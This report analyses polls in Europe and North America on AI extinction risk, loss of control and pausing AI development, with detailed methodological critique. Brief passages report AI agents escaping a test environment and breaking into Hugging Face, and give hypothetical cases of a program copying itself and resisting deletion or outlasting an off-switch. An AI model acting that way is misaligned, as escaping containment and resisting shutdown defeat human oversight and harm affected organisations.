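# European polling on catastrophic AI risk, superintelligence and slowing AI development

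## What these polls measure and how to read their figures

Polls on catastrophic AI risk ask members of the public whether artificial intelligence could kill or overpower humanity, and what governments and companies should do about it. American and British pollsters have asked such questions for some years. Few pollsters in continental Europe did so before September 2026, when such polls began in Germany, France, Spain and elsewhere. The percentages vary widely, and much of the variation comes from the questions, so readers need to know what the terms in a question mean before they can interpret its figures.

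### What the words mean

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all humans, which pollsters tend to word as "destroy humanity" or "wipe out humanity". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Catastrophic risk covers both, along with other very large harms. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. The term describes only ability, so a superintelligent system might be safe or dangerous. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI. It differs from a permanent ban and from regulation, which lets companies continue under conditions.

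A person's view on one of these questions does not determine their view on the others. Extinction could happen without any loss of control if a terrorist group ordered an obedient system to design a lethal virus. Loss of control could also happen without extinction, for example if a program copied itself between servers and resisted deletion but did no harm beyond wasting electricity. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may oppose a pause because they expect China to continue regardless, while someone who dismisses the risk may want a pause to protect jobs.

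In a September 2026 poll by the British firm Public First for the news outlet POLITICO, 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and 48.3% wanted a pause, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. At least 14% of the French respondents therefore saw the risk but did not choose the pause. The share is higher if some supporters of a pause did not see the risk.

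### Likelihood, fear, rank and policy

Headlines about "fear of AI" may rest on any of four kinds of question.

Some questions ask how likely an outcome is. An American survey of June 2018, whose questionnaire appears in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, asked how likely each of a series of global risks was and defined each one. It defined large-scale cyber attacks, for example, as attacks that cause large economic damage, tension between countries and a widespread loss of trust in the internet. Such definitions stop respondents from supplying their own idea of "large". Respondents can still interpret verbal scales differently, because one person's "moderate risk" of extinction may be one in a hundred and another's one in three, and the poll will count them together.

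Being concerned about an outcome is different from expecting it. The polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, but this doesn't show that 46% expected it to happen. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sensibly be very concerned about it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI from what they feel and how they act, and warn that none of these translates directly into another. They also looked at a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, and found that the vast majority concern thoughts and beliefs, with far fewer about feelings.

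Polls can also rank AI among other worries. YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. But rankings depend on what the pollster lists, and a list can suggest worries that respondents never had. The alternative is an open question, which lets respondents name causes themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked people for three possible causes of human extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities, an American research group. Comparing this with YouGov's 46% gives a rough idea of how much prompted concern (worry about a harm that the question itself names) exceeds what is already on people's minds. It is only rough because the surveys set different tasks and people may worry about more than what first comes to mind. Rethink Priorities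 considered an open question for its own large survey but dropped it as too slow and expensive, which helps to explain why nearly all the available figures measure prompted concern.

Policy questions ask people what should happen, and the most common mistake in reading the answers is to count support for one measure as support for a stronger one. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports majorities in all 11 countries surveyed for an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Someone can support such an authority and still want development to continue at full speed. Answers also depend on which consequences the question mentions. In the same survey, demand for strict rules on AI in the workplace was highest when the question described job losses with no extra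 profit for firms, and fell sharply when it described new jobs alongside the losses.

### Who answers, and how they answer

Most of these polls use quota samples. A polling company keeps a panel of people who have agreed to take surveys, usually online and for a small reward. It invites panel members until the sample matches the population by sex, age group and region. Public First's French sample of 2,094 adults, interviewed online, is typical in size and method.

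The match is never perfect, so the company then weights the answers. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 16% of the sample. Each of them counts as 20/16, or 1.25 people, and each older respondent as 80/84, or about 0.95. This corrects the imbalance in age, but not imbalances in traits the company hasn't measured. An online panel, for example, may well contain too many people who are comfortable with computers. That could bias answers about AI, though it is unclear in which direction. Dreksler and Law's review found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, yet sometimes more concerned about particular risks.

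Other surveys use interviewers. Investor.bg's *Евробарометър* reports that the research agency Verian conducted 26,421 interviews across the EU between 9 April and 4 May for the European Parliament's spring 2026 survey. Most were face to face, with some by video in five countries. People may answer an interviewer differently from an online form, so comparing such a survey with an online poll means comparing different methods as well as different dates.

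How a poll treats "don't know" answers can change its headline figure. If 45% want a pause, 35% do not and 20% are unsure, the pause has a plurality (the largest share, but less than half). Excluding the unsure turns that into a 56% majority. Offering a neutral option has a similar effect. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey of October 2023 in which 48% said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 38% said the reverse, so at most 14% took neither side. In another British survey that year, 58% expected AI's impact to be neutral. The questions were not identical, but opinion can hardly have differed that much. More probably, many people without a firm view choose the middle answer when it is offered and pick a side when it is not.

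Many respondents also agree with whatever statement someone reads to them, out of politeness, haste or lack of an opinion. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It inflates agreement with any statement, so the direction of the wording matters. Dreksler and Clare's article reports that 82% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. Acquiescence probably inflated that figure. The article also gives an international result from October 2022, in which 71% of respondents disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Acquiescence reduces disagreement, so this result is the more robust of the two. Pollsters can avoid the problem with a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick between two opposed statements, each with its own reason, but those reasons may influence the answers.

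According to Dreksler and colleagues, simple differences in terminology can also produce vastly different responses, as can changing the time span a question mentions, for example from five years to a lifetime.

### The margin of error

If a pollster repeated a survey with 2,000 different people, the percentages would come out slightly different. The margin of error is the range within which this sort of chance would usually move a figure. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it is

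1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

with p written as a fraction. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Take n = 2,000 and p = 50%. Then p(1−p) is 0.25, which divided by 2,000 gives 0.000125. The square root of that is 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0219, or about ±2.2 percentage points. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the POLITICO poll, gives the same figure as the poll's stated margin and notes that subgroups have larger ones. They grow quickly. For 200 respondents, perhaps the supporters of one party, the formula gives ±6.9 points.

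A comparison between two countries has a wider margin than either country's own figure, because chance affects both. The formula adds the two variances before taking the root:

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

With 2,000 people in each country and both shares near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √0.00025, or about ±3.1 points. A result of 50% in one country and 48% in the other is therefore no evidence that their publics differ. Polls of many countries need more caution because they allow many comparisons. Six countries make fifteen pairs, and even if all six publics thought alike, an average of 0.75 pairs would pass the 95% threshold, so such polls often show at least one gap that is due to chance.

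The lead of one answer over another in the same poll has its own margin of error, because a respondent who switches sides changes both totals. This margin is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁−p₂)²)/n). If 45% of 2,000 people prefer a pause and 40% prefer to carry on, the five-point lead is slightly larger than its margin of ±4.0 points.

This arithmetic assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection, and a quota sample of volunteers does not meet that condition. People who never join panels had no chance at all. Weighting also adds noise. In an extreme case, a pollster might have to count 1,000 respondents one and a half times each and the other 1,000 half a time each. The estimate would then be only as precise as one from 1,600 equally weighted people, and the margin would grow from 2.19 points to 2.45. Bias is a more serious problem. If people who join panels are keener on a pause than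 the public at large, the poll will overstate support by the same amount with 20,000 respondents as with 2,000. The published margin is most safely read as the minimum uncertainty in a figure.

### Why European evidence is scarce

Eurobarometer, the survey series that EU institutions use to follow public attitudes in the member states, seems never to have included a question on whether AI could wipe out humanity or whether its development should pause. An isolated question may exist, because the series is very large. Its Flash strand alone had reached survey number 584 by June 2026. That survey covered 25,904 people in all 27 member states, and The Brussels Times' *Survey reveals Europeans' mounting concerns over online risks and child safety* lists its subjects as children's safety online, disinformation, democracy, defence and energy.

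When Eurobarometer asks about AI, it asks about more immediate uses and harms. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively. In a survey on science, 38% trusted discoveries made with AI's help and a quarter did not, according to the European Commission's summary. The European Parliament's February 2026 survey measured worry about fake AI-generated content, among other concerns, Agence Europe reported. The 2026 Digital Decade survey covered stricter regulation and lost jobs, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωβαρόμετρο*. Another Eurobarometer on AI appeared in October 2026, but it surveyed businesses, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026).

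Academic work does not fill the gap. Dreksler and Law's review focuses on the United States and the United Kingdom. Its companion article identifies few surveys anywhere that have repeated the same AI questions over many years. The closest European examples it names are Germany's MeMo:KI and three British surveys.

Most of the direct polls therefore date from an unusual period. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. On 16 September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that work on self-improving models should slow, as Help Net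 Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the leading laboratories among her plans.

Public First interviewed its respondents from 13 to 15 September, when Coxon's resignation and Amodei's appeal were fresh in the news but before the speech. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also opens with that week's warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. It relates the episode to the theory of "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible the more often people meet it, whether or not it is true. Polls taken at such a moment may have recorded a lasting change of opinion or a brief reaction to the news.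 Distinguishing the two would require results from the same questions, asked of similar samples before the summer and again some months after it.

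## The six-country poll of September 2026

POLITICO put the same questions about extinction, a pause and international competition to adults in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. It published the American results on 16 September 2026 and the international comparison the following week. Public First interviewed more than 2,000 adults in each country online between 13 and 15 September, including 2,064 in the United States, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The firm has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group, as GZERO Media (2026) noted when reporting an earlier survey. POLITICO commissioned the poll, so no campaign group or AI company paid for it, although a news outlet does gain from a striking result.

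A British survey that Public First ran for POLITICO a month earlier gives an idea of the September poll's method. Walkden (2026) reports in *New Polling for POLITICO* that the firm weighted the answers by region, social grade (a British classification based on occupation) and "interlocking" age and gender. Interlocking weights correct each combination of age and gender separately, because a sample can contain the right number of men and the right number of people under 30 but still have too few young men. If the September poll used the same scheme, an imbalance in age or gender should not distort its totals much, which is useful because French men and women disagreed sharply on one of the questions.

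The poll did not cover Italy, any Nordic country or any of the EU's eastern members, such as Poland. In news reports on the poll, "Europeans" means people in four countries, one of them outside the EU.

The timing also limits what the figures can show, because the interviews came days after Coxon's resignation. On 14 September, while the US interviews were under way, President Donald Trump called the extinction risk a hoax, so some of his voters answered before he said so and others afterwards. The timing should affect comparisons between countries less than it affects the figures for each country, provided the news got similar attention in all six. It may not have, because the story was American and people in English-speaking countries probably followed it more closely. Worry about AI predates these events. In an earlier Public First survey of 15 countries, which GZERO Media reported in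 June, slightly more than one in three people placed the development of AI among their main worries for the coming five years.

### The risk that AI destroys humanity

News reports paraphrase the extinction question but quote its answer options. Respondents could say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that there is a significant, moderate or very low risk of this, or that there is no risk. The table shows the results for this question and the one on a pause, taken from Clubic, The Blaze, IrtaFax and To Pontiki's Greek-language article *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026). A dash means that none of these sources gives the figure.

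| Country | Almost certain | Significant risk | Moderate risk | At least moderate | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 20% | 26% | 63% | 48% | 31% |
| Canada | – | – | – | nearly two-thirds | – | – |
| United Kingdom | – | – | – | nearly two-thirds | 50.8% | – |
| France | 12.2% | 23.5% | 26.6% | 62.3% | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Spain | – | – | – | more than half | – | – |
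| Germany | – | – | – | more than half | 45.1% | – |
| All six | 12% (average) | – | 25.8% (average) | 55–65% | 45.1–50.8% | 30.6–39.8% |

Majorities in all six countries saw at least a moderate risk, with Germany and Spain clearly below the other four. These majorities depend on the respondents who chose "moderate". Without them, the share falls from 62.3% to 35.7% in France and from 63% to 37% in the United States. The totals for the six countries imply an average of about 61% for "at least moderate". Subtracting the 25.8% who chose "moderate" leaves roughly 35% who chose one of the two stronger answers.

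One reason to include "moderate" in the headline is that respondents who thought the danger negligible had two lower answers available, and between 22% and 33% in each country chose one of them. However, "moderate" was the middle of five answers, which tends to attract people without a firm view. The scale also had no plain "low", so someone who considered extinction unlikely, but not extremely unlikely, had to choose between "very low" and "moderate". The poll can't show how many people were in that position. The safest summary is that just over a third of respondents saw a serious danger, about a quarter saw some danger, and between a fifth and a third saw little or none.

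Several news reports blurred these distinctions. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk", but only 26% of Americans chose "moderate" and 37% chose something stronger. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented an estimate of risk as an emotion, and the terrified are a majority only if they include people who chose "moderate". POLITICO's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". This understates the share who think so, because anyone who sees even a very low risk thinks that AI could do it. In France, for example, only 6.3% ruled the danger out.

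"Almost certain" is the hardest answer to interpret. Americans chose it more often than the French by 4.8 points, well beyond the margin of error of ±2.1, but the French chose "significant" more often. When the two answers are combined, the countries differ by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of ±2.9. Americans were apparently no more likely to see a serious danger, but those who did more often chose the strongest wording. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the American result as a sign of the depth of negative opinion about AI, and cautions against taking majority opinion as a guide to the real danger. If that reading is right, some respondents may have chosen "almost certain" to express dislike of AI rather than because they expect everyone to die.

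Americans' answers also varied with their politics, though The Blaze reported that both sides "have the same fear". Most 2024 voters for both Kamala Harris and Trump saw at least a moderate risk, but the share was higher among Harris voters (72%) than Trump voters (61%). Most of the gap came from the "significant" option, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. Harris voters were also slightly more likely to choose "moderate" (29% against 27%), while 17% of each group chose "almost certain". If each group made up about three-tenths of the sample, or 620 people, the margin of error on the difference is about ±5 points, so the 11-point gap is probably real.

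### Pausing development

The pause question was a forced choice between two views. One was that AI is already good enough and its further development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue to bring "significant benefits". Respondents could also say they did not know, as about a fifth of Americans did.

The question's case for a pause combines two claims, that today's AI is good enough and that more advanced AI is dangerous, and people can believe one without the other. Someone who sees no danger might choose the pause because today's AI does all they need. Someone who fears future AI but finds today's unreliable might hesitate to agree that it is good enough. News reports of the wording also don't mention how long the pause would last, who would enforce it or whether other countries would have to stop too, so supporters may have had quite different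 policies in mind.

The mention of "risks" also does not show that respondents had extinction in mind. They were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them, so some of the support for a pause may come from people who worry about their work and give little thought to human survival. To Pontiki reports the jobs finding without percentages or a breakdown by country, so the size of the gap is unclear.

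Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in the United Kingdom, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted development to continue. Digi24's Romanian article *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* and the Greek site Dnews both reported that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause. To Pontiki was more careful, using the Greek term for a relative majority, or plurality. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, wrote only that a pause had more support than continuing.

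The more careful reports are right, because the pause had only a plurality in Germany, France and the United States. In the United Kingdom, support exceeded half by less than one point, which is within the 2.2-point margin of error. No country exceeded the British figure, so any majority in Canada or Spain could have been no larger. "Majority" is accurate only if the undecided are excluded. On that basis, 59% of the French and 61% of Americans preferred a pause. In Germany the share was at least 53%, even assuming that Germany had the highest support for continuing of all six countries.

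The pause's lead over continuing is more certain than any claim about a majority. The smallest lead the published ranges allow is 5.3 points (45.1% against 39.8%), and the margin of error on such a lead with 2,000 respondents is ±4.0 points. The pause was therefore ahead in every country by more than sampling error would usually produce.

It is less certain that the British wanted a pause more than the Germans did, but the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone. The gap was 5.7 points, nearly twice the margin of error of about 3.1 points for a difference between two samples of this size. Because these were the highest and lowest of six results, they need a stricter test than a pair chosen in advance. If support for a pause were the same in all six countries, the gap between the highest and lowest samples would exceed about 4.5 points only one time in twenty. The observed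 gap is above that threshold. If heavy weighting had reduced each sample to the precision of 1,600 people, the threshold would rise to about 5.0 points, and the gap would still narrowly exceed it.

So British support was probably higher than German support, at least among people who join online panels. France's position is less certain, because its figure is 2.5 points below the British one and 3.2 points above the German one, and neither gap would pass the stricter test. Even the gap between Germany and the United Kingdom is less than six points, which is small compared with the effect a change in question wording can have.

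Support for a pause differed little by party in France. Clubic reports it at 55.8% among people intending to vote for the left-wing New Popular Front, 50.6% for the centrist alliance Ensemble and 48.4% for the far-right National Rally. If the poll reached 300 intending voters for each party, the margin of error on the difference between two parties would be about ±8 points, more than the 7.4 points between the left and the far right. The small differences fit To Pontiki's report that caution about AI largely crossed party lines in Europe and Canada. All three parties' supporters backed a pause at least as often as the French public as a whole (48.3%), so support must have been lower among everyone else, a group that includes people who don't intend to vote.

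Political differences were larger in the United States. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%, a lead too small to distinguish from a tie. People who voted for neither candidate seem to have been much less decided, since only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters answered "don't know", compared with 22% nationally. If each candidate's voters made up three-tenths of the sample, about a third of the remaining respondents would have answered "don't know".

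### Falling behind other countries

The pause question did not mention that other countries might carry on developing AI, a drawback that Public First asked about separately. Respondents could accept their country falling behind others in AI if it developed the technology more responsibly and safely, or insist on keeping up even if that meant taking risks.

In both Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% accepted falling behind in exchange for more safety. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) overstates the offer by describing these people as willing to fall behind if safety could be guaranteed. The question did not offer a guarantee.

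The French were evenly divided, with 42.6% accepting a delay and 40.2% refusing it. The 2.4-point lead is well within its margin of error of ±3.9 points. Half of French men (50.3%) wanted France to keep up whatever the risk, compared with 31% of women. With about 1,000 people of each sex, that 19-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The French also seem to have liked a pause more than its possible consequence. At least 5.7% of French adults chose the pause without accepting that France might fall behind. These respondents may have imagined a pause that every country observed, or they may not have thought about rivals until the pollster raised the subject. In the United Kingdom, however, slightly more people accepted a delay (53%) than chose a pause (50.8%).

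One possible reason for French reluctance is the risk to Mistral, a French company that POLITICO named as the EU's most serious contender in advanced AI models. Mistral rejects a pause. According to Clubic, it has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. But national pride in an AI company can't be the whole explanation, because the United Kingdom has Google DeepMind, though it is American-owned, and the British were much more willing to fall behind. The pollsters did not ask people for their reasons.

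Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A similar share of French men took the same position. So on this question, the gap between men and women in one European country can be about as large as the political gaps that get more attention in America.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Many of the summer's warnings came from people who work at AI companies. The poll asked whether staff at AI laboratories truly believe that "AI will kill us all" or whether this is a marketing ploy to promote their products. In all six countries, more people thought the warnings sincere than suspected marketing. Among the French, 49.2% thought them sincere, 25.4% suspected marketing, and the remaining quarter chose neither. Suspicion was higher among people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2%. In the United States, Trump voters were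 more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

To Pontiki concludes that people in North America and Europe consider the warnings well founded. The question doesn't support that conclusion, because it was only about the motives of the people giving the warnings. A respondent can think Coxon is honest but wrong. Both answers can also be true in some cases, since an employee may fear the technology while the company uses that fear for publicity. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish-American AI company Legora, seemed to have something like this in mind when a reporter asked him about the summer's hacking incidents. He thought much of the attention was marketing that exaggerated what the models could do.

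Some respondents believed in the danger without trusting these employees. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, but only 49.2% judged the warnings sincere, so at least 13% of French adults held the first view but not the second. They may have learned to fear AI from other sources, such as films or the hacking incidents.

### Fear and experience

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, read the results as a familiar kind of technology panic, in which people greatly fear the future although there are few harms today. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. He argued that most people have not felt its benefits but have heard many frightening stories about its future. He accepts that people's fear of AI currently exceeds their experience with it, and expects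 their experience to catch up.

The poll's figures on AI use support only part of this. In France, 22% of respondents never used AI and another 14.2% used it less than a few times a month. The total of 36.2% matches Chilson's "at least a third", but nearly two-thirds used AI more often. Chilson and Magyar Nemzet both move from the third who hardly use AI to a claim about what most people have experienced, which the figures do not support. An online panel may well miss people who avoid technology, so the true share of non-users could be higher, but it would have to be much higher for most French adults to have little experience of AI. Chilson could reply that many users have benefited little so far, but then more use would not necessarily bring the reassurance he expects.

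Inexperience with AI can't explain all the fear either. In France, 62.3% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, while 36.2% rarely or never used AI. Even if every infrequent user saw such a risk, the remaining 26.1% of respondents would be more regular users, or about 41% of that group. The true share is almost certainly higher, because it is very unlikely that all the infrequent users agreed.

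The youngest French adults do not fit Chilson's account well. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, yet 55.3% of them wanted a pause, the highest share in any age group. Even if all the non-users wanted a pause, at least 53% of the young people who did use AI must have wanted one too. The sample probably contained only about 220 people of this age, which gives a margin of error of nearly seven points, so they may not be the age group most in favour of a pause. Still, nothing here suggests that familiarity had made them comfortable with faster development. But young people also differ from their elders in other ways. For example, they are more likely to be looking for a first job, which could raise support for a pause among frequent users and hide a calming effect of experience.

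Spain is better evidence for Chilson's theory. It was the only country where fewer than a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and one of the two where fewer people saw a moderate or greater risk of extinction. The other was Germany, which doesn't fit the theory because at least a third of respondents there rarely or never used AI. With such mixed results, six countries are too few to settle the matter. A better test would compare frequent and infrequent users of the same age within each country.

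Even if people who use AI more were clearly less worried about it, that would not show what they had learned from using it. Someone who has spent a year drafting letters with a chatbot knows a lot about whether it is useful, but much less about whether anyone could control a far more capable system. Experience might well reduce their fear of extinction without giving them much evidence about the risk.

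## Other questions about extinction and loss of control

Public First asked respondents to rate the risk of extinction on a scale. Other pollsters have asked Europeans whether they believe AI will take over, whether they fear it, what it brings to mind, or which causes of human extinction they think are most likely. The share giving the alarmed answer ranges from 9% to 75%. British results from late 2025 suggest that most of this spread comes from differences in the type of question.

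### Fear of AI that acts on its own

The most direct German question about fear of AI comes from a poll commissioned by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry. Bitkom Research telephoned 1,006 people aged 16 and over in the week of 5 October 2026, and 49% feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, according to ap Verlag's *Not-Aus für KI*. The margin of error is about ±3 points, so the true share could be slightly above or below half.

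The interviewers first described AI systems that plan tasks, make decisions and carry them out entirely on their own, and asked whether respondents felt more confident or more worried about them; 47% said confident and 49% worried. They then asked which of several statements about such systems were true, including the one about extinction. This order may have made the danger easier to imagine, because respondents had just been thinking about machines that act without people. People also tend to agree with statements they are asked to judge true or false, so the 49% result on extinction is more likely to be too high than too low.

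Answers differed greatly by age. Among people aged 65 and over, 61% feared extinction, compared with 34% of those under 30. dts Nachrichtenagentur (2026), a German news agency, rounded the older group's figure up to two-thirds. If the survey included about 250 people in the older group and 180 in the younger, the margin of error on the difference is about ±9 points, well below the 27-point gap. Confidence in autonomous AI was almost the same among people under 30 (58%) and those aged 30 to 49 (57%), but only 34% among those aged 65 and over, so the drop must come somewhere after 50.

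Lack of experience may be part of the reason. In June 2026 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, found that 52% of people over 60 never used AI programs, while 69% of those aged 16 to 29 used them often. That fits Chilson's argument that fear currently exceeds experience. However, in YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), 70% of Germans aged 65 and over said they understood at least a fair amount about what AI is. YouGov questioned them online, though, and so missed the people with the least experience of computers. Bitkom's telephone interviews could reach some of those people, which is an advantage when the oldest respondents are the most afraid.

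### Fear, optimism and an off-switch

In the same survey, 92% wanted every AI system to have an off-switch, and 56% saw AI as more of a chance than a risk for humanity. The share who feared extinction and the share who saw AI as more of a chance add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents must have held both views. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 27%. People who fear extinction are probably less optimistic than average, so the real overlap is likely between 5% and 27%. Only 8% did not ask for an off-switch, so most people in the overlap probably also wanted one.

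Their answers can be consistent. Someone might think AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity and a much higher chance of curing major diseases. She could fear extinction, since the statement was only about what AI *could* do, and still see more opportunity than risk because she expects things to go well. She could also want an off-switch because it might reduce the 2% risk.

Another person with the same estimates might decide that no cure is worth a 2% chance of everyone dying, and call AI more of a risk. The 56% therefore reflects both what people expect to happen and how they weigh a small chance of an enormous loss, so it can't show that a majority considers the risk of extinction small.

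Respondents may also have had different kinds of AI in mind. The extinction statement was about systems acting on their own, while a judgement about AI and humanity in general can include uses such as medical scans and translation. Bitkom's earlier release *Die Menschen wollen KI und haben auch Angst vor ihr* ("People want AI and are also afraid of it") shows how much opinion depends on the use. In that survey, 75% wanted AI in nursing care, for example to monitor older people's health, but only 48% wanted it in the military and 38% in the care of small children.

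The results may also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Bitkom's published wording has two questions, one about confidence or worry and one about whether statements are true or false, so the 56% probably comes from a statement too. If so, acquiescence would raise both the fearful and the optimistic figures, and some people who seem to hold both views may have no firm view.

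Acquiescence alone cannot explain why 92% of respondents wanted an off-switch, but that figure is a poor measure of fear. Even if everyone who feared extinction wanted a switch, at least 43% of respondents wanted one without having that fear, which is 84% of those who did not fear extinction. They may have been thinking of faulty machinery, or have seen no downside to a safety device. Companies could also keep developing more powerful systems with a switch in place, so the 92% is weak evidence of support for a pause. People can also want a switch without believing that it would work. A program that had copied itself to other computers could keep running after someone switched off the original.

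*Not-Aus für KI* rightly presents control as a common wish, but its headline, in which 92% "demand" more control, overstates what was agreement with a statement. EU law requires less than these respondents want. As ap Verlag points out, the AI Act will require a stop button or a similar procedure for high-risk systems, but not for all AI, from December 2027 at the earliest.

More Germans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Bitkom survey, 80% agreed that AI in the wrong hands was a danger to humanity, 31 points more than feared that autonomous AI might wipe out humanity. Some of the gap arises because "danger" is a weaker term than "wipe out". The rest may well reflect fear of deliberate misuse, which involves no loss of control.

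### Believing it and thinking of it

In a 2020 Bitkom survey of 1,004 people in Germany aged 16 and over, 20% thought that machines would eventually take over the world. The gap between this figure and the 49% of October 2026 doesn't show that fear grew, because the 2020 statement was about what machines *will* do and the 2026 one was about what AI *could* do. Someone who has always considered a disaster possible but unlikely would have rejected the first and accepted the second. The statements also describe different outcomes, since machines could take over the world without killing anyone.

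The two surveys can at least be compared by age group. In 2020, 25% of Germans over 65 expected a machine takeover, compared with 15% of those under 30. In both surveys, older Germans were more than one and a half times as likely as the youngest to give the alarmed answer, so the age gap predates both ChatGPT and the events of 2026.

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, YouGov asked British respondents whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). "Realistic" falls between "could" and "will", so a result from this question would be hard to compare with either of Bitkom's results.

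Pollsters have also asked what people associate with AI. The main German example is Allensbach's survey for the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which covered 1,047 people between 5 and 17 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. When asked which terms they connected with AI, 77% chose "progress" and 70% "helpful". According to press reports, 55% feared a loss of control, 53% found AI impenetrable and 44% found it eerie.

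These answers seem to come from the same list of terms. If they do, "feared" is too strong, because a person can associate a word with AI without being afraid. "Loss of control" is also vague on its own. Some respondents may have pictured a system that nobody could stop, and others their personal data or an algorithm rejecting a loan application. If the answers do share a list, at least 32% of respondents must have linked AI with both progress and loss of control, so the mixture of hope and unease in Bitkom's survey was already common before the summer.

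In autumn 2023, while the United Kingdom was hosting a summit on AI safety, YouGov asked Britons what came to mind first when they thought of AI. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, 18% thought first of the risks to humanity's survival, and half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. The gap between this 18% and the German 55% is not evidence that Germans were more worried, because Allensbach's respondents could choose several terms.

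### Choosing the likeliest causes of extinction

The lowest figures come from questions that ask people to choose between AI and other dangers. In August 2025 YouGov gave people in nine countries a list of possible causes of human extinction. The American version, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked which were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and allowed up to three choices. Between 9% and 16% of people in each country picked robots or AI, according to YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*. Nuclear war came first in every country, with 53% to 65%.

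This YouGov survey has the widest European coverage of any of these extinction questions. Ecommerce Germany's *AI in Germany* lists samples of 2,316 people in Germany, 2,192 in Great Britain, 1,056 in Spain, 1,035 in Italy, 1,002 in France and 947 in Denmark. YouGov's article gives a range rather than a figure for each country, so we can't tell whether Italians chose AI more often than Danes. The share was at most 16% in both Italy and Denmark, neither of which was in the POLITICO poll. Neither YouGov nor Public First included the Netherlands, Poland, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway or Finland in these surveys. In the Netherlands, about 11% answered the Existential Risk Observatory's open question with AI.

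In France, no more than 16% put AI among the three most likely causes in August 2025, yet 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk of extinction from it in September 2026. Opinion may have changed in those 13 months, but the results are also consistent with no change. Because respondents to the first poll could choose only three causes, someone who saw a serious risk from AI but greater risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics would have left AI off the list.

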